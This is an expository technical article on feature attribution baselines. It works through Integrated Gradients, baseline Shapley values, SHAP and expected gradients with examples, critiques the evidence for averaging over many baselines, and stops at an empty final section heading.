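# Averaging feature attributions over many baselines: what it fixes, what it cannot fix, and when it can be proved to work

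## Feature attribution, baselines and what is being averaged

A machine-learning model turns a list of input values, called features, into an output. In a model that scores loan applications, the features might be income, age and existing debt, and the output an estimated probability of repayment. A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that splits the model's output for one input among that input's features. It is meant to show which features drove the prediction, and by how much. Modern models such as tree ensembles and deep neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the parameters, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

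Most popular attribution methods score a feature by comparing the input with a reference input, the baseline. Different baselines give different scores, and often no single baseline is better justified than the others. A common remedy is to compute the scores against many baselines and report the mean. Expected gradients and several other methods do this, as does SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, when the user supplies a comparison dataset. To judge this remedy, one has to know exactly what is being averaged, so the full definitions follow.

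### What people want from the scores

People usually want attribution scores for some practical task. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), whose main theorem limits what such scores can reveal, describes two. In recourse, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some feature would raise the output. The spurious-feature test checks whether the output responds at all to something that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Both tasks concern the model's local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value while the other features stay fixed.

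Users do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) systematically reviews business research papers that used SHAP or LIME (a method that fits a small linear model around the input). Of those papers, 75.4% inferred a direction of influence from the scores and 97.8% inferred a strength. A typical claim is that positive SHAP values indicate a "facilitative effect" on the outcome and negative ones a "suppressive effect". The review criticizes such claims for drawing conclusions about the world from scores that describe a model. An earlier question is whether the sign is right even about the model.

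### Why most methods need a baseline

Feature attribution is easiest for linear models. If $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p$, the coefficient $\beta_j$ gives the effect of feature $j$ everywhere, and a natural score for one particular input is $\beta_jx_j$. Chen and colleagues note that this score implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, which can be an arbitrary reference point. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if the designer codes male as 0, but −10 if the designer codes male as 1, even though the man and the model are the same. Writing the score as $\beta_j(x_j-b_j)$ for a baseline $b$ at least makes the choice of comparison explicit.

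For a non-linear model, the obvious replacement for the coefficient is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output in each feature at the input, which needs no baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, rejected it with a one-feature example, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At the input $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no credit for the rise. They count this as a failure, and it is one if the goal is to account for the whole rise, but zero is the correct answer if the question is how the output changes when $x$ moves a little from 2.

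Methods that compare an input with a baseline require someone to choose that baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using one that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition or an all-zero embedding vector for text. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest choosing the baseline to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, they would use a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only features the applicant can change receive attribution. Chen and colleagues are more doubtful that a neutral, uninformative baseline exists in general, and they give this as a reason people use a distribution of baselines.

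### Two ways to compute a score

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, walks in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and collects slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(f,b,x)=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The integral is the average slope in feature $j$ along the line. The score multiplies this slope by the factor in front, which is the signed change in feature $j$ from one end of the line to the other.

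Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,3)$, where the output is 6. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$. With baseline $(0,0)$ the line consists of the points $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$:

- for $x_1$, the mean slope is $\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=1.5$ and the displacement is 2, so the score is 3;
- for $x_2$, the mean slope is $\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=1$ and the displacement is 3, so the score is 3.

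With baseline $(4,1)$ the line consists of the points $(4-2\alpha,\,1+2\alpha)$:

- for $x_1$, the mean slope is $\int_0^1(1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha=2$ and the displacement is −2, so the score is −4;
- for $x_2$, the mean slope is $\int_0^1(4-2\alpha)\,d\alpha=3$ and the displacement is 2, so the score is 6.

So the attribution is $(3,3)$ against one baseline and $(-4,6)$ against the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function at the input $(1,1)$, where changing the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the scores from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(0,1)$. They regard both results as valid answers to different comparison questions. That seems right, and it means that a score is incomplete without its baseline.

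Baseline Shapley values reach their scores by another route. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. If $v(S)$ is the profit that a group $S$ earns on its own, and $N$ is the set of all $p$ players, player $j$ receives

$$\phi_j(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$ when the players arrive in random order, so the formula is $j$'s average contribution on arrival. Applying it to a model requires defining what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi use the name baseline Shapley for the version in which absent features take their baseline values, $v(S)=f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})$. This method starts at the baseline, switches the features to their input values one at a time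 in random order, credits each feature with the resulting change in output, and averages the credits over the orders.

With two features there are only two orders. For the product model and baseline $(4,1)$, switching $x_1$ first changes the output by $f(2,1)-f(4,1)=2-4=-2$, and switching it second changes the output by $f(2,3)-f(4,3)=6-12=-6$. The mean is −4. For $x_2$ the two changes are $12-4=8$ and $6-2=4$, with mean 6. These are the Integrated Gradients scores again, and the agreement is no accident of the numbers: for $x_1x_2$ both methods reduce to

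$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1).$$

The two methods give different attributions on other functions. Sundararajan and Najmi compute both for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives $(180,36)$ and baseline Shapley gives $(170,46)$. Both pairs add up to 216, the total change in output.

### Completeness and linearity

That both pairs sum to the same total is an instance of completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Write $\phi_j(f,b,x)$ for the score of feature $j$ under either method. In symbols,

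$$\sum_{j=1}^p\phi_j(f,b,x)=f(x)-f(b).$$

For Shapley values this holds because, in any one order, the successive changes telescope to $f(x)-f(b)$. For Integrated Gradients it follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the sum over $j$ of $(x_j-b_j)\,\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

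The 2017 paper claims completeness for every continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that Lerma and Lucas later showed this to be false in general. Completeness can fail because the line from the baseline to the input may run along a kink. For example, the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a gradient at almost every point of the plane, but at no point of the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Completeness does hold if $f$ is continuously differentiable everywhere. It also holds, on an open domain, if $f$ obeys a slope bound (a limit on how fast the output can change with the input) and has a gradient at almost every point of every line between a baseline and an input.

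The second property, linearity, concerns additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each, with no interactions. A method is linear, in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues use, if each feature's score in such a model depends only on that feature's own function:

$$\text{if } f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^p f_j(x_j),\quad\text{then}\quad \phi_j(f,b,x)=\phi(f_j,b_j,x_j).$$

The right-hand side is the attribution for a model with a single feature, which by completeness equals $f_j(x_j)-f_j(b_j)$. The two properties together therefore fully determine the attributions for additive models, so Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values must agree on them.

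Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use "linearity" for a stronger property, that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. Both methods also satisfy this. It implies the narrower property when combined with completeness and the rule that a feature the model ignores scores zero, because only the $f_j$ term then contributes to the score of feature $j$.

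### The averaged attribution

Let $\mu$ be a baseline distribution, a probability distribution from which one draws a random baseline $B$. It may be a whole training set with equal weight on each row, or all its mass may sit on one point, in which case there is a single baseline as before. The averaged attribution is the expected single-baseline attribution:

$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mu}\big[\phi_j(f,B,x)\big].$$

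Both properties carry over to it, at the cost of one line each, provided the expectations exist:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\phi_j(f,B,x)\Big]=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mu}[f(B)],$$

$$f=\sum_j f_j\ \Rightarrow\ \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(f_j,B_j,x_j)\big]=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the marginal distribution of feature $j$ under $\mu$. Completeness now refers to the mean output over the baselines rather than the output at one baseline. Neither line requires the features to be independent under $\mu$. Sundararajan and Najmi observe more generally that several such properties still hold after averaging, and Bilodeau and colleagues define SHAP and Integrated Gradients for an arbitrary $\mu$ from the start.

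SHAP with a background dataset already averages attributions over baselines, though it is not usually described that way. In its marginal form, SHAP fills in the absent features with values from the background rows and takes the mean output as the value of a group of features: $v_\mu(S)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mu}[f(x_S;\,B_{N\setminus S})]$. This averages outputs before the Shapley formula is applied. But the formula is a weighted sum of values of $v_\mu$, so averaging the baseline Shapley values over the rows gives the same result. Sundararajan and Najmi call this random baseline Shapley. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) proved the equivalence in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* to correct an earlier SHAP procedure for neural networks, which had used the mean of the inputs as its only baseline.

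Conditional SHAP draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones, so it does not average over a fixed set of baselines. It can credit a feature that the model never uses if that feature correlates with one the model does use. The original SHAP paper defined its values conditionally but computed the marginal form for convenience. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues on causal grounds that the marginal form was the right quantity all along. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, it is also the most common implementation.

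Choosing $\mu$, like choosing a single baseline, is part of defining the question. Chen and colleagues explain a neural network's mortality prediction for a 67-year-old man in two ways. Compared with the general population, his age and sex account for most of the high predicted risk. Compared with men over 60, they no longer matter, and he may have no cause for concern. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) applies this point to computation. Sampling rows from the training set approximates the Shapley values for the training distribution, whereas compressing the set to a few cluster centres defines a different distribution and therefore a different target. A user who treats the second method as a faster version of the first will mistake the difference between their results for sampling error.

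### The product model, averaged

With equal weight on the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$, the averaged attribution for $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ is the mean of $(3,3)$ and $(-4,6)$, which is $(-0.5,\,4.5)$.

| Comparison | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Baseline (4, 1) | 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean of the two attributions | 2 (mean) | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
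| Mean baseline (2, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The last row shows what happens if one averages the baselines first and explains afterwards. Feature $x_1$ then has the same value in the input and in the baseline, so it scores 0, and $x_2$ takes the whole difference of $6-1=5$. Averaging attributions and averaging baselines are different operations, and for this model the gap has a simple form. Expanding the formula for $\phi_1$ gives

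$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(x_1x_2+x_1b_2-x_2b_1-b_1b_2).$$

Only the last term involves both baseline values, so only that term can differ between the two operations. The averaged score minus the mean-baseline score is $-\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[B_1B_2]-\mathbb{E}[B_1]\,\mathbb{E}[B_2]\big)$, or minus half the covariance of the two features among the baselines. Here that is $-\tfrac12(2-2\times0.5)=-0.5$, and the same calculation gives −0.5 for $x_2$. If the covariance were zero, the two operations would agree. Shuffling each column of the baseline set separately makes the covariance zero. It yields the four equally likely baselines $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(4,0)$ and $(4,1)$, and the averaged attribution becomes $(0,5)$.

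Sundararajan and Najmi use the same product function to show that such shuffling changes the scores. With baselines $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the scores sum to 0.5 before the shuffle and 0.75 after it. In an additive model the covariance drops out, but averaging the baselines still generally gives a different result from averaging the attributions, because the mean of $f_j(B_j)$ need not equal $f_j$ at the mean of $B_j$. For linear models the two results are always the same, which is why the mean input works well enough as a baseline there.

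The negative sign of $x_1$'s averaged score, −0.5, is more troubling. The model's slope in $x_1$ at the input is $x_2=3$. With $x_2$ held at 3, the output is $3x_1$, so raising $x_1$ by any amount from any starting point raises the output. A user who read the score as a direction of influence, as three quarters of the papers in the business review did with their scores, would lower $x_1$ from 2 to 1 to raise the output, but the output would fall from 6 to 3.

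The arithmetic is correct. Each single-baseline score is a displacement times a mean slope: $2\times1.5$ for the baseline $(0,0)$ and $-2\times2$ for the baseline $(4,1)$. Both mean slopes are positive. The minus sign in −4 means only that $x_1=2$ is below its baseline value of 4. Someone who knows the baseline for that score can divide −4 by −2 to recover the mean slope of +2, which has the right sign, at least for this model. This division is impossible after averaging, because the displacements +2 and −2 average to zero. The averaged score is the difference between the two mean slopes, $1.5-2=-0.5$, which depends on how the model behaves along two long lines that meet only at the input.

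The score also depends on how many baselines of each sort the user includes. With weight $w$ on $(0,0)$ and $1-w$ on $(4,1)$, the score of $x_1$ is $3w-4(1-w)=7w-4$. Although the model and its slope of 3 stay the same, the score is negative for $w$ below 4/7 and positive for $w$ above it. At 4/7 the score is zero, which Liu and colleagues read as no effect.

The pair $(-0.5,\,4.5)$ exactly accounts for why the output at $(2,3)$ is 4 higher than the mean output over the two baselines. Recourse and the spurious-feature test instead require the value of $f(2+t,\,3)$ for small $t$. What, if anything, can a user learn about these values from the averaged number?

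## Methods that average over baselines, and why they rest on heuristics

Researchers started averaging over baselines to repair a defect in Integrated Gradients, not to learn how the output changes near the input. The Integrated Gradients score for feature $j$ contains the factor $(x_j-b_j)$, so a feature whose value equals its baseline value scores zero, regardless of how the feature affects the model's output. Baseline Shapley values have the same defect, because switching a feature from its baseline value to an identical input value cannot change the output.

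### Black pixels and missing features

A common baseline for images is an all-black picture, which gives every black pixel a score of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. The network classifies the photograph correctly, but the black parts of the whale get no credit. With a baseline of any other single colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. The paper also imagines a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient with a reading of 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar scores 0 for this patient, although such a reading would be fatal.

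The zero would be the right score if the baseline value meant that the feature was absent, because absent features should get no credit, a property called missingness. In game theory, missingness is unproblematic because a player is either in the group or out of it. But a neural network needs a number in every input slot, and that number usually means something. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a feature with the categories 0, 1, 2 and 3, a zero is one of the categories. Pictures that look empty to people can have the same problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave image classifiers pictures made up entirely of filler and found that, for most kinds of filler, the classifier still confidently predicted some class.

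Sturmfels and colleagues examined several other single images as baselines. The image farthest from the input in total pixel difference avoids the zero scores, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy of the input changes smooth areas very little, which biases the scores towards fine detail. In an image of random noise, some pixels match the input by chance and score near zero, leaving specks in the attribution. Averaging over many noise images removes the specks. The user then assumes a distribution of values for a missing feature instead of one particular value.

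A toy version of the blood-sugar model shows how far this repair goes. Let the predicted risk be $f(s)=\big((s-100)/100\big)^2$, where $s$ is the reading, so that risk is lowest at 100 and equals 1 at a reading of 0. With one feature, the score is just the difference in output. For the patient with $s=0$:

- against the baseline 0, the score is $f(0)-f(0)=0$;
- against the equally likely baselines 70, 100 and 130, where the risks are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, the score is $1-0.06=0.94$.

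Averaging has fixed the case it was meant to fix, but patients with a risk of exactly 0.06 now score zero. Their blood sugar readings are either about 75.5, where risk falls as blood sugar rises, or about 124.5, where risk rises with it.

In every additive model with continuous feature functions, some value of each feature still scores zero after averaging. The averaged score of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(B_j)]$, which is zero when $f_j(x_j)$ equals the mean of $f_j$ over the baselines. If the baseline values lie in some interval, that mean lies between the smallest and largest values of $f_j$ on the interval, so by the intermediate value theorem $f_j$ equals it somewhere in the interval. For a linear model, the value that scores zero is the mean of the baselines. If uniform noise between 0 and 255 replaces a black image as the baseline, mid-grey pixels score zero instead of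 black ones. With a single baseline, the user knows which value scores zero regardless of the model, but after averaging, that value depends on the model as well as the baselines.

### Expected gradients

The best-known method of this kind averages Integrated Gradients over the training data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, called it expected gradients. Computing a full path integral for each of thousands of baselines would be expensive, so they treat the position on the path as another random quantity and sample both together:

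$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim\mu,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_j-B_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(B+\alpha(x-B)\big)\right].$$

The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a baseline $b$ at random from the training set.
2. Draw a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point $z=b+\alpha(x-b)$ on the line from $b$ to $x$.
4. Compute the gradient of the output at $z$.
5. Multiply the slope in each feature $j$ by $x_j-b_j$.
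6. Repeat $k$ times and average the results.

Take the product model $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ again, with the two baselines $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$. Suppose the first draw is $b=(4,1)$ and $\alpha=0.25$. The point is $(3.5,\,1.5)$, the gradient there is $(1.5,\,3.5)$, and multiplying by the displacements $(-2,\,2)$ gives $(-3,\,7)$. If the second draw is $b=(0,0)$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the point is $(1,\,1.5)$, the gradient is $(1.5,\,1)$, and the result is $(3,\,3)$. The mean of the two draws is $(0,\,5)$, while the exact averaged attribution is $(-0.5,\,4.5)$. The scores from the two draws sum to 5, but completeness requires 4. A user can make the same comparison to see whether $k$ is large enough. Sturmfels and colleagues, who used 500 draws per image, observe that expected gradients needs more draws to satisfy completeness than Integrated Gradients does with one baseline.

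Erion and colleagues wanted the method mainly for training. They add to the training objective a penalty that pushes the attributions towards a desired pattern, such as similar scores for neighbouring pixels. The method does not have to be right about any individual prediction for this purpose, and a single draw per training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Integrated Gradients would need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for every attribution.

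### Other choices of what to average over

Users who do not want to use training data can average over noise. The uniform version draws each pixel independently from its valid range. The Gaussian version adds random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input itself, so that $b=x+\varepsilon$. It looks like a cautious choice, since the baselines stay near the input, but it has a strange consequence. In a linear model with coefficients $w_j$, each draw gives feature $j$ the score $-w_j\varepsilon_j$, which averages to zero. The exact averaged attribution is therefore zero for every feature, however large its coefficient. Whatever remains after $k$ draws is sampling error, with a typical size of $\sigma|w_j|/\sqrt{k}$ and a random sign. For a smooth non-linear model and small $\sigma$, a Taylor expansion gives

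$$\Phi_j\approx-\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j^2}(x),$$

so the slope drops out and only the curvature remains. (Clipping the noisy pixels to their valid range, as Sturmfels and colleagues do, disturbs the cancellation for very dark and very bright pixels.)

G-DeepSHAP averages over training rows, or over a chosen subgroup of them, and approximates the Shapley values that Sundararajan and Najmi call random baseline Shapley. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, designed it for chains of models in which each model's output is an input to the next, such as a bank's loan model that uses another company's credit score. For each baseline, it starts at the last model and works backwards. At every stage, it divides the attribution of an intermediate value by the change in that value between baseline and input, then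 uses the result to scale the contributions of the stage's own inputs. Each company can do its part of the calculation without showing the others its model. However, the resulting attributions are biased relative to the true Shapley values, and the method does not guarantee that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

Shapley Integrated Gradients chooses its baselines by proportional sampling, so that the averaged Integrated Gradients scores approximate Shapley values. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, show that, under certain hypotheses, a set of baselines corresponds to the groups of players in the Shapley formula. In simulations in GridWorld, a simple grid environment, the averaged scores were close to Shapley values. This is one of the few methods here with a stated target for the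 average, though that target is another attribution.

Weighted Integrated Gradients drops the equal weights. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, start from six baselines per image: black, white, the image's median colour, the mean colour of its corners, and two random images. For each baseline $b^{(k)}$, the method computes the Integrated Gradients scores and masks the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral value. A binary search finds the number $D_k$ of pixels at which the output has dropped to half its original value. A small $D_k$ counts as a sign of a good baseline, and the weights are

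$$w_k=\frac{1/D_k}{\sum_l 1/D_l}.$$

With two baselines, $D_1=1{,}000$ and $D_2=2{,}000$ would give the weights 2/3 and 1/3. The result is still an averaged attribution, but its baseline distribution changes with the input and the model. Completeness still holds if the weighted mean output replaces the plain mean. Linearity in the narrow sense of Bilodeau and colleagues fails because, even in an additive model, changing the function of one feature can change the weights, and through them the scores of all the other features.

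Some recent methods change the reference or the path instead of averaging. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the absence of information at the output, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method starts at the input and searches for a sequence of inputs whose predictions move towards that uniform prediction along a shortest path in the space of probability distributions. It then adds up gradients along the sequence. On six ImageNet architectures, it improved most clearly on the Magnitude Aligned Scoring metric and was only competitive on others. The user no longer has to pick a baseline image but still has to choose a reference prediction, and Martino and Tschiatschek say that non-uniform predictions may suit other problems.

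### The evidence that averaging helps

Most tests of these methods remove features in order of their scores and measure how the output changes. If removing the top-scoring features makes the output drop quickly, the attribution counts as good.

In a 2020 study, Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images but did not name a best method. They removed the top-scoring pixels by replacing them with a mean value or by blurring them. Averaging over training images or uniform noise did better than most alternatives, though a single blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. When they removed a box around the centre of mass of the scores, all methods performed about the same and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

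Their most convincing demonstration tests attributions against a known answer. They altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, then trained a network on them. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced a more natural-looking map of the digit but missed the corner. So an averaged attribution can reveal a large dependence of this kind, while a natural-looking map may not show what the network relies on.

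Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with single-baseline Integrated Gradients on 18 benchmarks built from synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, and they report $p=7.2\times10^{-5}$ from a binomial test. This is the probability of getting 17 or more heads in 18 fair coin tosses, $19/2^{18}$. But the test assumes that the benchmarks are independent, and these are all variations on one procedure, which keeps or removes features, ranks them by positive, negative or absolute score, and masks them in one of three ways. The margins were also small, between 0.1% and 7%. For example, on the benchmark that keeps the most positive features and masks the rest with their means, expected gradients scored 3.731, Integrated Gradients 3.667 and the plain gradient 0.096, so almost all of the improvement over the gradient came from using a baseline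 at all, and very little from using many.

In the G-DeepSHAP paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested for the black-pixel defect directly. They trained a network with 75.56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and explained its predictions once with a single black baseline and once with 1,000 random training images as baselines. Dark pixels received little credit with the black baseline, even where they looked important, but a lot with the training images. The same happened with two other methods, Integrated Gradients and IME.

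This confirms that averaging removes the defect, but a linear model that gives every pixel the same coefficient $w$ would produce much the same pattern. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores 0 and a white one scores $255w$. Averaging over training images with a mean brightness of, say, 120 changes these scores to $-120w$ and $135w$, and pixels of brightness 120 score 0. The comparison uses absolute values, so dark pixels gain a lot of credit even though the model treats all pixels alike. The experiment therefore does not show whether the network relies on dark pixels.

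Haug and colleagues compared baselines on tabular data in 2021. They used four attribution methods and five datasets, including spam emails, card fraud and the COMPAS records on reoffending. They replaced the top-scoring features with random noise and measured the loss in F1 score, which combines precision and recall. No baseline was best in every case. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines did well on average, while uniform noise and maximum distance often barely beat random scores. For images, uniform noise had been among the best baselines. One reason they suggest for its poor results on tables is that it is too unlike real rows. The study describes averaging the results only for the blurred baseline, over 1,000 orderings of the columns, so it compares kinds of baseline more than it tests averaging.

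In the newest of these comparisons, Tran and colleagues tested Weighted Integrated Gradients on seven networks, using correctly classified images. Deletion is the network's mean output as the test masks more and more of the top-scoring pixels, so lower is better. Overlap measures how many of the top-scoring pixels fall inside the object's human-drawn outline, so higher is better.

| Network | Deletion, equal weights | Deletion, fitness weights | Overlap, equal weights | Overlap, fitness weights |
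|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.418 | 0.462 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.414 | 0.459 |
| ResNet50 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.390 | 0.448 |
| ResNet101 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.463 |
| VGG16 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| VGG19 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.427 | 0.459 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.387 | 0.409 |

The weights improved results on every network, by an average of 27% for Deletion and 12% for Overlap, but took 5.7 times the computing time. The paper calls the equal-weights column "Expected Gradients", but that column averages over the same six artificial baselines, so the table contains no comparison with averaging over training images. The method also chooses its weights by masking top-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls, which is almost exactly what Deletion measures, so an improvement on Deletion is to be expected. Overlap is more independent,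 but it gives high scores to maps that cover the object whether or not the network uses the object, so a perfect attribution would score badly on the altered digits.

### What the methods are supposed to recover

In this literature, it is often hard to find out what an attribution is meant to estimate. The sampling algorithm converges to $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$, but that is only a definition, and users don't consult attributions to learn the value of $\Phi_j$. The equivalence between $\Phi_j$ and marginal Shapley values shows how to compute the number for SHAP, but not what a user may conclude from it.

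Tran and colleagues come closer to stating a target. They posit a set of truly relevant features for each input, and assume that with a smaller-$D_k$ baseline, more of the positive scores fall on that set, on average over inputs. From this they prove that weights that decrease with a baseline's rank do at least as well on average as equal weights. Nobody can observe the set itself, so they check the assumption using annotated object outlines instead. They acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee anything for an individual image.

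Averaging also leaves the original choice in place. The user now has to choose a distribution instead of a point, and Sturmfels and colleagues themselves ask, "Have we simply postponed the problem?" It is tempting to answer that a spread-out distribution at least expresses ignorance, but spread-out on which scale? Suppose a model's output is simply the applicant's income, and baselines range from 10,000 to 100,000:

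- If incomes are uniform over this range, their mean is 55,000, and an applicant earning 45,000 gets an averaged score of −10,000.
- If the logarithm of income is uniform, the mean is $90{,}000/\ln 10\approx39{,}100$, and the same applicant scores about +5,900.

Although both distributions look neutral, they give scores with opposite signs. Using the training data avoids this problem, but then the score depends on which examples happen to be in the training set.

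Papers in this area often support their methods with axioms. Erion and colleagues emphasise completeness and implementation invariance, the requirement that equal functions get equal scores. These are theorems about the form of the scores. But completeness is one equation for $p$ unknown scores, and it holds for every baseline distribution, so it cannot favour one over another. None of the axioms refers to a task. In the product model, $x_1$ had a slope of +3 but a score of −0.5, and that score satisfies completeness, linearity and implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That would be fair if users only wanted to divide credit, but when a loan applicant uses the scores to choose which feature to raise, whether the choice is right does not depend on which axioms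 one prefers.

### Deletion tests need a baseline of their own

Without a stated target, researchers use deletion tests, which also require choosing a baseline because removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The choice of replacement can determine which attribution scores best, and a linear model is enough to show why.

Let $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i w_ix_i$, and let the test replace a removed feature $i$ with the value $r_i$. Each removal lowers the output by $c_i=w_i(x_i-r_i)$. If the test removes the features in the order $u_1,\dots,u_p$ and adds up the outputs after each removal, the total is

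$$\sum_{i=1}^p\Big(f(x)-\sum_{m\le i}c_{u_m}\Big)=p\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^p(p-i+1)\,c_{u_i}.$$

The first removal counts $p$ times and the last only once, so the total is lowest when the features with the largest $c_i$ are removed first. $c_i$ is the Integrated Gradients score with baseline $r$. If the test draws its replacements from a distribution, the best order in expectation ranks features by $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[r_i])$, which is the averaged attribution for that distribution. So in a linear model, averaging over any baseline distribution gives the best possible expected result on the test that draws its replacements from the same distribution.

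Picard and colleagues derive a contradiction of this kind from two common replacements. When the test sets removed features to zero, the best ranking follows $w_ix_i$, which favours Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and several related methods. When the test adds noise drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, they conclude that the best ranking follows the coefficients $w_i$ alone, which favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The second result contains a slip. The noise raises a feature by ½ on average, which changes the expected output by $+\tfrac12w_i$, so the total is lowest when the smallest coefficients go first, the reverse of the order they give. The contradiction remains after this correction, as shown by the model $3x_1+x_2$, whose output at the input $(2,1)$ is 7.

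| Order of removal | Outputs with zeros | Total | Expected outputs with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 8.5, 9 | 17.5 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 6, 0 | 6 | 7.5, 9 | 16.5 |

Lower totals are better, so for the same model and input, $x_1$ ranks first when the test uses zeros and $x_2$ ranks first when it uses noise.

Deep networks do not obey this algebra, but rankings of attribution methods are unstable for them too. Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed substantially depending on the filler that replaced the deleted pixels. The reverse test, which starts from an image of only filler and inserts the top-scoring pixels, gave steadier rankings. However, about 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution, where the network may behave very differently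 than it does on real pictures.

If the linear result carries over roughly to networks, it would explain why the blurred baseline did well in the earlier test that removed pixels by blurring. Testing directly on the recourse or spurious-feature task would avoid the circularity of using blurring in both the baseline and the test, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran such tests.

### When dependence on the baseline is correct

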